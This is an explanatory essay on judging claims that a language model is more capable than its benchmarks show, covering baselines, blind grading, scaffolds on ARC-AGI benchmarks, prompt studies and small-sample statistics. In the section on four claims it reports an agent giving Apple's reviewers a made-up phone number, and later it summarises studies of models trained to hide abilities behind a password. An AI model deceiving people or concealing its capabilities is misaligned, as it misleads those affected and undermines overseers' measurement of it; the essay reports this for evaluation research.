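# How to judge small experiments that claim a language model is far more capable than its benchmarks show

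## What these reports claim, and an example to judge

Researchers compare language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Sometimes someone asks a model a few hard questions using a special prompt or procedure, and reports that the model is far more capable than its benchmark scores suggest. Some of these people have found something real, but others have measured the effect of how they chose the questions, ran the model or marked the answers. It is often hard to tell which from the write-up alone.

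### Why a score can be too low

The claim is plausible because a benchmark score depends partly on how the model is tested. In the simplest set-up, the model gets each question once, in one wording and without tools, and only its first reply counts. Aali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* that testing frameworks such as HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) typically use a single static prompt, so a score can reflect the choice of prompt as much as the model's ability. They tried five prompting methods on six models and seven benchmarks, and found that the choice of prompt could materially change the rankings.

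Rewording a question without changing its meaning can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested about twenty models on questions from six benchmarks and on equivalent rewordings of each question, typically seven to ten. They call a question brittle for a model that solves it in some wordings but not in others. For the median model, 37% of questions were brittle in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 55% in TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. A model's benchmark score therefore falls between the share of questions it solves in every wording and the share it solves in at least one.

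That range can be narrow, though. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the models failed most questions in every wording, so only 6% were brittle. Most of the models in the study answered without extended reasoning, so the exact shares may not hold for models that reason at length first.

Scores can be too low for reasons other than wording. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a model may fail a task it could do because it runs into a rate limit or a broken web form. Limited budgets can also lower scores, since nobody can spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred benchmark tasks. But Kapoor and colleagues note that scores can also be too high, because test questions leak into training data and developers can optimise a model for any task specified precisely enough to mark automatically. So there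 is no general reason to presume that a model is better than its score.

Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, a surrounding program or light further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. A tester can write prompts that encourage the model to split a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They can also run the model inside a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), a program that feeds it prompts, tools and memory. The institute treats elicitation as safety work because a tester who skips it may underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the model. It cites research estimating that the gains are equivalent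 to those from five to twenty times more training compute.

An elicitation gain is the rise in a model's success rate that the elicitation method causes. An artefact is an apparent gain that comes from how somebody ran, chose or graded the experiment. One result can include both. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), warns of errors in both directions: default settings can hide a capability, and an experimenter can tune a method so closely to the test questions that the result misrepresents what the model can do.

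### Four claims in one headline

The statement "The model can solve problems that its benchmark scores indicate are beyond it" usually combines four claims. They need different evidence, and each can be true or false separately.

One claim is "this system solved these questions." The system includes the model, the prompt, the scaffold, the tools and the person who steps in when it gets stuck. One success is enough to show that something is possible, and Kapoor and colleagues make a fair case for tests that small. They gave an AI agent (a model that runs in a loop and uses tools) the single task of building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it lost track of where certain credentials were. The result is believable because they disclosed so much. They described the intervention, gave the cost (about $1,000,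 nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review) and reported from the logs that the agent had given the reviewers a made-up phone number.

Anyone who wants readers to accept such a claim must show them the questions, the system's full output, and every attempt and human intervention. The best protection against a hopeful grader is blind grading, in which the grader cannot tell which condition produced an answer. If a judge model (a language model used to grade answers) does the grading, somebody should check a sample of its verdicts against human ones. If the system might report success every time, the tester also needs a negative control, a case where the right answer is "nothing here".

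*The method beats the same model without it.* This is a claim about cause, so it needs a baseline, which is the same model's result on the same questions without the method. The baseline should have the same budget of attempts, tokens (the chunks of text providers use to meter a model's work), time, money, tools and human help. Attempts are easy to overlook. Under a rule called best of k, the tester runs the model k times on a question and counts it as solved if any one attempt is right, so the side with more attempts has an advantage. The International Network also insists on the same scoring criteria and graders for both sides of any comparison, because otherwise a difference in grading can be mistaken for a difference in answers.

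A baseline doesn't show which part of the method produced the result. When Faghih and colleagues had the small model Qwen-3 8B answer the same TruthfulQA question twice in the same wording, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time. With two different but equivalent wordings, this rose to 17.2%. So almost any rewriting of a prompt will flip some answers, whatever the theory behind it. A sham control accounts for this by using a procedure as long and elaborate as the method, but without the ingredient said to matter.

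Some informal reports include a baseline. *Thought Simulation*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a two-step prompt that supposedly nearly doubles a model's success rate on reasoning tasks. It reports that Claude 4 Sonnet solved about 35% of 17 tasks, or roughly six, with ordinary prompting. That is a small number of tasks, but it gives readers a figure to compare the two-step prompt's result with.

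To support the claim that a model beats earlier models, someone has to run the earlier models on the same questions and put as much effort into eliciting their capabilities. Comparing a new model that uses a clever procedure with an old model's published score changes both the model and the procedure. Giving every model an identical prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their own kind of test cannot cleanly rank models, because results can vary more between runs than between agents.

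Which model ranks higher can even depend on what counts as success. Faghih and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, had average success rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other across rewordings of MMLU questions. The older model led by 10.0 points when a model had to get all five wordings of a question right, but the newer one led by 9.3 points when one right answer in five was enough.

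*The result holds for the whole field of questions.* A person who solves five problems in number theory with a model's help may want to draw a conclusion about mathematics as a whole. To support it, they would need enough questions, chosen by a stated rule, to represent the field. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The margin of error on generalized accuracy is wider, so a clear difference between two models on a benchmark may not be clear across the field it samples.

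Asking more questions of the same kind won't help if they don't test the claimed ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, discuss this as construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, starts from the complaint that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same as general capability.

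Claims about a whole field should also be tested on held-out questions, which neither the model nor the claimant has seen before the test. The International Network says that tuning a method on the questions used for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Pre-registration, or publishing the questions, conditions and analysis plan before there are any results, makes it much harder to pick the favourable questions afterwards.

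### A real case: Method Iteration

*Method Iteration*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is a good example of a report that makes such a claim openly. It proposes a way of prompting that "causes better responses to hard problems", where "hard" means nearly impossible. Its examples include a plan to reduce global emissions significantly on a budget of $10,000 and a ten-minute plan for an independent developer to build the seed of a superintelligence.

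The technique is a loop of four steps. The user asks the model to state a method for answering the question, then to follow it. Next, the model criticises its answer. Last, it criticises the method, works out how the method led to the faults in the answer, and proposes a better method for the next round. The author guesses that this works because a single reply is a sample from a huge space with almost no structure, whereas a method shapes every answer that follows from it, so improvements to the method compound.

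As evidence, the author links to two conversations with GPT-5, one about superintelligence and one about climate change, and writes, "I sense the responses improve each loop." The author thinks five to ten loops by hand are enough to bring out something like real creativity. The author has run dozens of loops but not hundreds, wonders where the improvement would level off and the procedure would break, and asks readers to try it and say how it went.

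The post does well to name the model, give the full procedure and link to transcripts, so anyone with access to the model can try it. But the central claim is causal (the technique makes the model's answers better), and the only measure of improvement is the author's own impression. The post has no scores and no ordinary GPT-5 answers for comparison. Each loop takes four calls to the model, so five to ten loops take twenty to forty calls, and a fair baseline would have to use as many calls in some other way. The author does mention alternatives, such as telling the model to "try again but better", or having it brainstorm ten responses, criticise them and pick the best, and says that these only polish the answer. These alternatives are close to a sham control. The post would be much more convincing if the author had shown their outputs next to the others and let a stranger rank them blind.

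The choice of problems is another weakness, because nobody can mark a plan for superintelligence right or wrong. Someone, apparently a reader, responded to the post by asking for something checkable, such as whether the loop helps a model count letters or reverse strings, raises its score on an IQ test, or produces better fiction than the model normally writes. The post is mostly a proposal and an invitation, so I would not call it a failed experiment, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that GPT-5 is more capable than its benchmarks show.

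### The six-question report

Real posts vary in their strengths and gaps, so it helps to have one example that can be analyzed in full. The six-question report is invented and involves no real model or author.

In the example report, the author tests a language model identified only as "Model A", which scores 20% on a benchmark. Using a method the author does not publish, Model A solved five of six hard questions. It had an hour for each question, while the benchmark allowed only one reply. The author chose the six questions and graded the answers, and nobody ran Model A on them without the method. The author concludes that the benchmark badly understates what Model A can do.

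Five out of six can't be compared directly with 20%, because the two figures come from different questions and conditions. If the grading holds up, the author has shown that a system that includes Model A solved five particular questions. The author's other claims have no evidence yet, because there is no run without the method, no result from an earlier model on the same six questions, and no rule that would let six questions represent a field. The author may still be right, and the method may be excellent.

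There is no accepted standard to look up for judging such cases. In January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", and the draft guidance it announced covers automated benchmarks, which are very different from six questions marked by an author. The checks below are ordered to save work, since a baseline on badly chosen questions is worth little, and a result that fails one check doesn't need to go through the rest.

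1. The questions: how many are there, who chose them, and could the model have seen them before?
2. The baseline: how does the same model do on the same questions without the method?
3. The budget: did both sides get the same attempts, time, tools and human help?
4. The grading: who marked the answers, and could they tell which condition produced them?
5. The withheld details: what can nobody check while the model or the method stays secret?
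6. The weight of what remains: how far should the result shift a reasonable person's opinion?
7. The settling test: what experiment would decide the matter, and what would it cost?

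## How large real gains from prompting and tools have been

On the same model and the same questions, the measured effects of prompting and tools range from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 80. The largest gains came from changing what the system could remember, or from running several models many times and choosing well among the answers. Changing only the wording of a prompt has usually moved scores by a few points, and has sometimes lowered them.

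### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a score of 60% does not mean the model finished 60% of the games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark using two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard scaffold, the model chooses what to write in its notes and carries them forward through the game. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it grows too long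 (OpenAI calls this compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
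| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. With the setting held fixed, the gain was 36 points at max and 80 at low. Once Astra could keep its reasoning, the effort setting hardly mattered. A bigger budget can't explain this gain, because the better runs cost less at every setting, and where both scaffolds solved a game, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

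OpenAI had described the likely cause two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the games. They found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

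OpenAI tested its own model on public games and has an interest in a higher score. But ARC Prize has no such interest, and its result with Astra on non-public games supports the same conclusion.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many people compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard scaffold, Astra scores 62.7%, which is 55 points above Sol. The remaining 37 points came with the change of scaffold and effort setting.

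### Many candidates and a judge on ARC-AGI-2

An independent researcher working alone can also produce a large gain. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) describes a system he built for ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and may submit two guesses.

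Land's system collects up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. For some candidates the model is given the grids as text, for some it is given a picture, and for others it writes a program that transforms the grid. If the early candidates agree, the system stops there to save money. Three runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates together with their reasoning and names a first choice, worth two points, and a second choice, worth one. The system uses the two grids with the most points as its guesses.

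The system scored 72.9%, the highest verified result on the leaderboard in early February 2026. By themselves, the models it used scored 52.9% (GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting) and 37.6% (Opus 4.5). These are fairer baselines than Land's, which are 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. He calls both standalone models, but the Gemini entry in his table is from Poetiq, whose system refines the model's answers, so that entry also used a scaffold.

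That is a gain of 20 points over the better of these two, but Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2. He thinks failed calls to OpenAI's servers inflated his bill. His own run on the public puzzles cost $19.69 per puzzle, still about ten times the GPT-5.2 figure.

The result is credible because ARC Prize itself ran the system on puzzles Land had not seen. The system scored only about three points lower on these than on the public puzzles he had used to tune it, where it scored 76.1%. Part of that drop may have come from a privacy setting that stopped the models from running and correcting their code.

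It is less clear which parts of the system produced the gain. A full run costs about $2,400, so Land mostly analysed the one public run instead of removing parts and running the system again. In that run, the system got 128 of 167 test grids right. Choosing the most common candidates instead of using the judges would have lost seven of those, and one more came from letting the judges combine pieces of several candidates into a new answer. A simple vote would therefore have got about 120 right, which suggests that most of the advantage came from having many varied candidates.

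Land also reports that prescribing a way of reasoning, or having a model refine its answer repeatedly, made the candidates more alike and lowered the score. Both techniques are common in the special prompts people post online.

### The estimate of five to twenty times more compute

The AI Security Institute estimates that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The estimate appears to come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), whose abstract contains the same two numbers. That paper is nearly three years old and mostly covers models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, so the estimate is better treated as a record of past gains than as a reason to expect large gains everywhere.

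Davidson and colleagues used a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, to compare improvements on different benchmarks. They applied a technique to a model trained with an amount of compute C, then estimated how much training compute, C′, a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. The gain is the ratio C′/C, so a technique that lifts a model to the level of one trained with five times as much compute has a gain of 5.

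The ratios were calculated from published results, without new experiments. Many are only lower limits, based on a small model that beat a larger one with the technique's help. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about twenty times more training compute, so the ratio is above 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even with a translation tool, so the ratio is 1, meaning no gain.

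Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques improved performance as much as more than five times the compute would, and some as much as more than twenty times. Some estimates were much higher, while some tasks showed no improvement. They say they have low confidence in each individual estimate, and that a technique that matches five times more compute on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall. Their list also mixes kinds of elicitation that a prompt-writer should consider separately, including further training on cleaned data and a method that generates 100 solutions and has a trained checker pick one, at about 200 times the usual running cost.

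Some of the gains from prompting are now built into models. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, improved results on several benchmarks about as much as using nine times more compute. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with more recent models, they found smaller gains. Today's leading models reason before they answer without being asked, so adding such a prompt to a current model should not be expected to produce the 2022 gain.

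### What wording alone has done

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested one elaborate prompt on successive OpenAI models, using GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. The prompt instructed the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", to use only the numbers given in the problem and to avoid outside common sense. Khan compared it with the question alone and with an ordinary request to think step by step.

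| Model and number of questions | Bare question | Step by step | Constraining prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

The constraining prompt scored highest on the two older models but not on GPT-5. Khan calls this the Prompting Inversion. He thinks the rules stopped GPT-4o from adding irrelevant assumptions but made GPT-5 interpret questions too literally. In one case, GPT-5 refused to calculate a lemonade stand's revenue because "the same price" might have meant the same total.

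The results support this theory only modestly. Khan asked each model each question only once and reports no margins of error, and the lead on GPT-4o is four questions out of 100. One of the questions behind that lead is faulty. It asks for the sixth term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, where the gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o continued the pattern and answered 17. Khan marked this wrong because the rule stated in the question gives 18, but that rule doesn't fit the earlier terms. His version label for GPT-5 is also dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model he tested.

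The most reliable result comes from 1,317 questions, on which the elaborate prompt did no better than the question alone. But GPT-5 already solved 94% of them, so any prompt could add at most six points.

A thermodynamics benchmark left much more room for improvement. In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 33 undergraduate questions with four options each, under 17 prompts that included short instructions, various forms of structured reasoning, a persona and emotional appeals. They ran the whole set three times for each prompt to separate the prompt's effect from random variation between runs.

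Across 17 prompts, average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, with an uncertainty of about three points on each average. The choice of prompt made a real difference, but elaborate prompts had no clear advantage. Short instructions did about as well as several of the structured methods, and prompts that told the model to eliminate wrong options did worse. In a separate experiment with ten runs, the plain request "Please answer the following single-choice question" scored 52%. The best of the 17 prompts scored only about two points higher than this, and the worst scored 16 points lower. Changing the model mattered far more, since 19 models given the same plain request scored between 20% and 88%.

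The same prompt can also help one model and do nothing for another. *Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) tested a prompt that tells the model to check what a document does and does not establish before answering questions about it. Three judge models marked the answers to the first 100 public questions of FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether answers keep to a supplied document.

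GPT-4o improved by 11.8 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.6, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.3. With 100 questions, only GPT-4o's gain looks large, and it is uncertain. Yaron and colleagues give GPT-4o's score without the prompt as 73.5% in one place and 78% in another, for what should be the same questions. With the 78% baseline, the gain would be 7.3 points. Yaron and colleagues work for the company that developed the method. Their prompt included three worked examples for GPT-4o but only one for Gemini, which may account for some of the difference between the two models' gains.

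Their experiment on a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-mini, is more informative because it covers 500 questions and tests the prompt and further training both separately and together. The original model scored 55.0% without the prompt and 58.5% with it, a difference that chance could explain. After further training on conversations that used the method, the model scored 55.0% without the prompt and 72.7% with it. A prompt that seems useless may therefore help a model that has been trained to follow it, but the experimenter has then changed the model as well as the prompt.

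### Abilities that testers knew were there

When a prompt fails, researchers usually can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the prompt didn't elicit it. They can avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it.

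In experiments by Hofstätter and colleagues, prompting recovered a model's hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, where the ability was hidden in a way that was harder to undo, only fine-tuning (further training on examples) recovered it. The researchers therefore recommend fine-tuning to any tester with enough access to the model, but most people who write informal reports don't have that access.

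These results may not carry over to ordinary models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind, warns that a deliberately locked ability may work differently inside the model from one hidden for other reasons. How much a technique recovers also depends on how well the researchers locked the model.

Daniel Filan found a natural example while learning Ancient Greek and described it in *My unsupervised elicitation challenge*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent Anthropic model, made mistakes in a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from an early chapter of his textbook, but could correct them when he gave it fairly specific hints. Filan challenged people who knew no Greek to get a fully correct answer from the model, and later offered $100 and a textbook as a prize. They could give the model any Greek textbooks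 they liked, but couldn't tell it the answer.

The mistakes were in the accents, which change according to the neighbouring words. Filan had good evidence that Opus 4.6 could apply the rules. When he gave it an English translation of the passage and asked for the Greek, it got all the accents right, though it made another small spelling error.

Filan's *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* reports that he received a little over 20 submissions, and that none of those using Opus 4.6 succeeded. Participants typically had the model check its own work, or generated many attempts and had it pick the best. Filan's impression was that these methods did worse on average than asking the plain question with extended thinking turned on. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent about $100 on tokens running a program that coordinates several agents, which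 also failed. One participant got a correct answer from Opus 4.6 with a prompt that seemed fair, but only after Filan had told them the solution.

Just over a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Filan tried it without properly turning on its thinking setting, saw it fail and assumed the challenge was still open. With the setting on, Opus 4.7 solved the exercise in one go. He suspected that the new model might split Greek text into tokens more conveniently, but a reader who compared the two models found almost no difference in how they split it.

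This exercise is a clear case of a model that had the relevant knowledge but kept failing to use it, even when motivated people tried the standard methods. It was only one exercise, with strict marking, so it can't establish how often elicitation succeeds in general.

### Do current models have a large unused reserve?

People who expect large gains from elicitation can cite all these cases. OpenAI argues that a benchmark score always depends on the settings as well as the model, and says it had previously traced another surprisingly low score to a scaffold that discarded reasoning. At least one of Land's candidates was correct on 144 of the 167 test grids, 16 more than his finished system solved, so a better way of choosing among them would have raised the score without better models. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues predicted that cheap techniques would keep making models more capable, because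 researchers combine them and improve on earlier versions.

The opposing argument is that these gains are mostly temporary, because developers build whatever works into the next model. Land expects the gap between a system like his and its best single component to narrow, and notes that models released after he submitted his system had already narrowed it at a fraction of the cost. Khan speculates that prompt engineering may be a passing practice that will end up as "writing clear instructions". The Greek exercise fits this view, since a new release solved in one attempt what no submission using Opus 4.6 had solved.

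Some of the evidence for elicitation methods is also open to doubt. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) examine methods that steer a model towards true answers without giving it any correct answers to learn from. They accept that these methods have improved accuracy on many tasks, but argue that the test datasets differ from many real ones in ways that could make the results too optimistic.

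Part of the disagreement is about what should count as the model's own ability. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its products use, since those match real use. ARC Prize keeps its Standard scaffold to give every company's model the same minimal interface, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. On that view, a model that plays badly when it has to choose which notes to keep has a real weakness, and a scaffold that saves its reasoning for it hides that weakness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. The higher score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what a user can achieve.

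The evidence supports the claim that some models have untapped ability on particular tasks. Sol and Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, because the test withheld memory that their developer had trained them to use, and Opus 4.6 did with Greek accents. There is much less evidence that a clever prompt can bring out untapped ability across many subjects. General-purpose methods failed to bring out Opus 4.6's ability with Greek accents, and the thermodynamics prompts barely improved on a plain request.

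### When to expect a large gain

Large gains have occurred when the usual test left out something the task needed. ARC-AGI-3 is a long series of actions in which each depends on what the player has learned so far, so losing the earlier reasoning lowered scores a great deal. Keeping that reasoning helps little on a question that takes a single reply. Tools can matter even more. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that used GPT-4 with web search and laboratory equipment to synthesise chemicals, which GPT-4 could not do alone. They did not try to quantify such gains.

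A gain like Land's requires the model to find the right answer at least occasionally and the system to have some way of recognising it. On 23 of the 167 test grids, none of his candidate answers was right, and the judges solved only one of those, by combining parts of several answers. Generating all the candidates also costs money. If the model almost always succeeds already, as GPT-5 did on Khan's word problems, there is little left to gain.

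In the six-question report, Model A scores 20% on a benchmark and then solves five of six hard questions (83%). If the unpublished method only changes the wording of the prompt, a true gain near that size would be far larger than any that Khan, Geißler and colleagues or Yaron and colleagues measured. A large gain would be much less surprising if the method used the hour per question to give Model A tools, a lasting memory or many attempts. The author doesn't say which it was, so readers can't yet tell which expectation applies.

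## What a handful of questions can show

The evidence for the method in the six-question report, whatever that method was, is six graded answers. If we assume for now that the author graded them correctly and chose the questions fairly, Model A solved five of the six, or 83%. But readers want to know the true rate, which is the share of such questions the system would solve if asked an unlimited number of them.

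A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The exact method, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, finds each end separately. For the author's five successes in six questions, the lower end is about 36%, the true rate at which five or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 99.6%, the rate at which five or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. So the result fits both a system that solves little more than a third of such questions and one that almost never fails.

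That range is very wide, but it excludes Model A's benchmark score of 20%. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of exactly five successes in six attempts would be 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8, and the chance of six would be 0.2⁶. The two add up to 0.0016, or about one in 625, so luck is a poor explanation for the result.

But the 20% comes from other questions. If the author happened to pick six questions that Model A could solve half the time without help, it would solve five or more of them 11% of the time.

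These sums also depend on the six questions being separate pieces of evidence. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used a benchmark that turns school mathematics problems into templates, each with many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it and scored a small model on them. The score had a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

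The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, gives a rough estimate of the loss, where m is the number of questions from each source and ρ measures how alike the results from one source are, with 1 meaning identical. Qiu's estimate of ρ for the mathematics templates was 0.74. Six variants of one problem would therefore have a design effect of 4.7 and be worth only about 6/4.7, or 1.3, independent questions. For coding tasks from the same software project, ρ was about 0.04, so six of those would still be worth about five. Readers of the six-question report should therefore check whether it used six different problems or one problem in six forms.

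### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars use the normal approximation, which treats the possible scores as following a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for benchmarks with many questions. For a score s on n questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For five correct answers out of six, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the interval runs from 54% to an impossible 113%. For six out of six, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, even though the system could still fail on other questions.

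In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of test results from known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Intervals based on the normal approximation, or bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, did badly on small sets. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also did poorly.

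The normal interval is much less reliable with six questions. If a system's true success rate is 80%, the interval contains that rate only 72% of the time, mostly because the system gets all six right in about a quarter of experiments, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 100%.

| Method | Interval for five of six | Interval for six of six |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 54% to 113% | 100% to 100% |
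| Exact | 36% to 99.6% | 54% to 100% |
| Wilson | 44% to 97% | 61% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 42% to 96% | 59% to 99.6% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters for the six-question report, because all three intervals start well above 20% and are more than 50 percentage points wide.

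### Comparing the two conditions question by question

Once a tester has a baseline on the same questions, the simplest way to compare the paired results is the sign test, which Dixon and Mood described in 1946.

The tester discards every question on which both conditions succeeded or both failed, since those don't favour either side. Each remaining question is a win for the method or for the baseline. If the method made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%.

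With six questions, the method reaches that level only if it wins all six. The chance of six coin tosses all landing the same way is 2/64, or 3.1%. The numerator is 2 because a two-sided test also counts the case where the baseline wins all six.

The six-question report can't reach the 5% level on a two-sided test, whatever a baseline run shows, because the method failed on one question. In the best case for the method, Model A would fail all six questions without it, which would give five wins, one tie and a p-value of 6.3%. If Model A solved only the question that the method missed, the split would be five to one and the p-value 22%. A one-sided test, which counts only wins for the method, would give 3.1% for five wins and a tie, but the author would have had to choose that test before seeing the results.

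A test this small will miss most real improvements, so failing to reach the 5% level doesn't mean the method failed. Five wins and no losses would still be encouraging and a good reason to run more questions.

Pairing cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. An easy question is usually easy for both sides, so it barely affects the difference between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. When two typical models score about 50% and only their overall scores are compared, the difference must be about 11 points to be significant. Comparing question by question lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

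### More runs or more questions

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. A tester can average out this variation by asking each question several times. Miller separates it from the variation that comes from the choice of questions:

Variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the formula, n is the number of questions and K is the number of runs per question. B is the variance of the model's true success rate across questions, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. Adding runs reduces only W's contribution to the total variance, while adding questions reduces the contributions of both B and W.

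Miller works through a case in which questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the variance between questions (B) is 1/12 and the average variance within a question (W) is 1/6. Asking six questions once each then gives an average score with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Asking the same six questions ten times each lowers it to 13 points, and further repetition can't lower it below about 12. Asking 60 different questions once each also takes 60 runs, but lowers it to 6.5 points.

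Those figures apply to a claim about the whole field of questions. If the claim is only about how often the system solves these six, the variance no longer includes B and is W/(nK). Ten runs of each question give a standard deviation of about 5 points.

Repetition can help even less on real benchmarks than in Miller's example. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues ran most models at a low temperature, which makes answers less random. They warn that repetition could narrow the interval more at a higher temperature or with more problems of middling difficulty.

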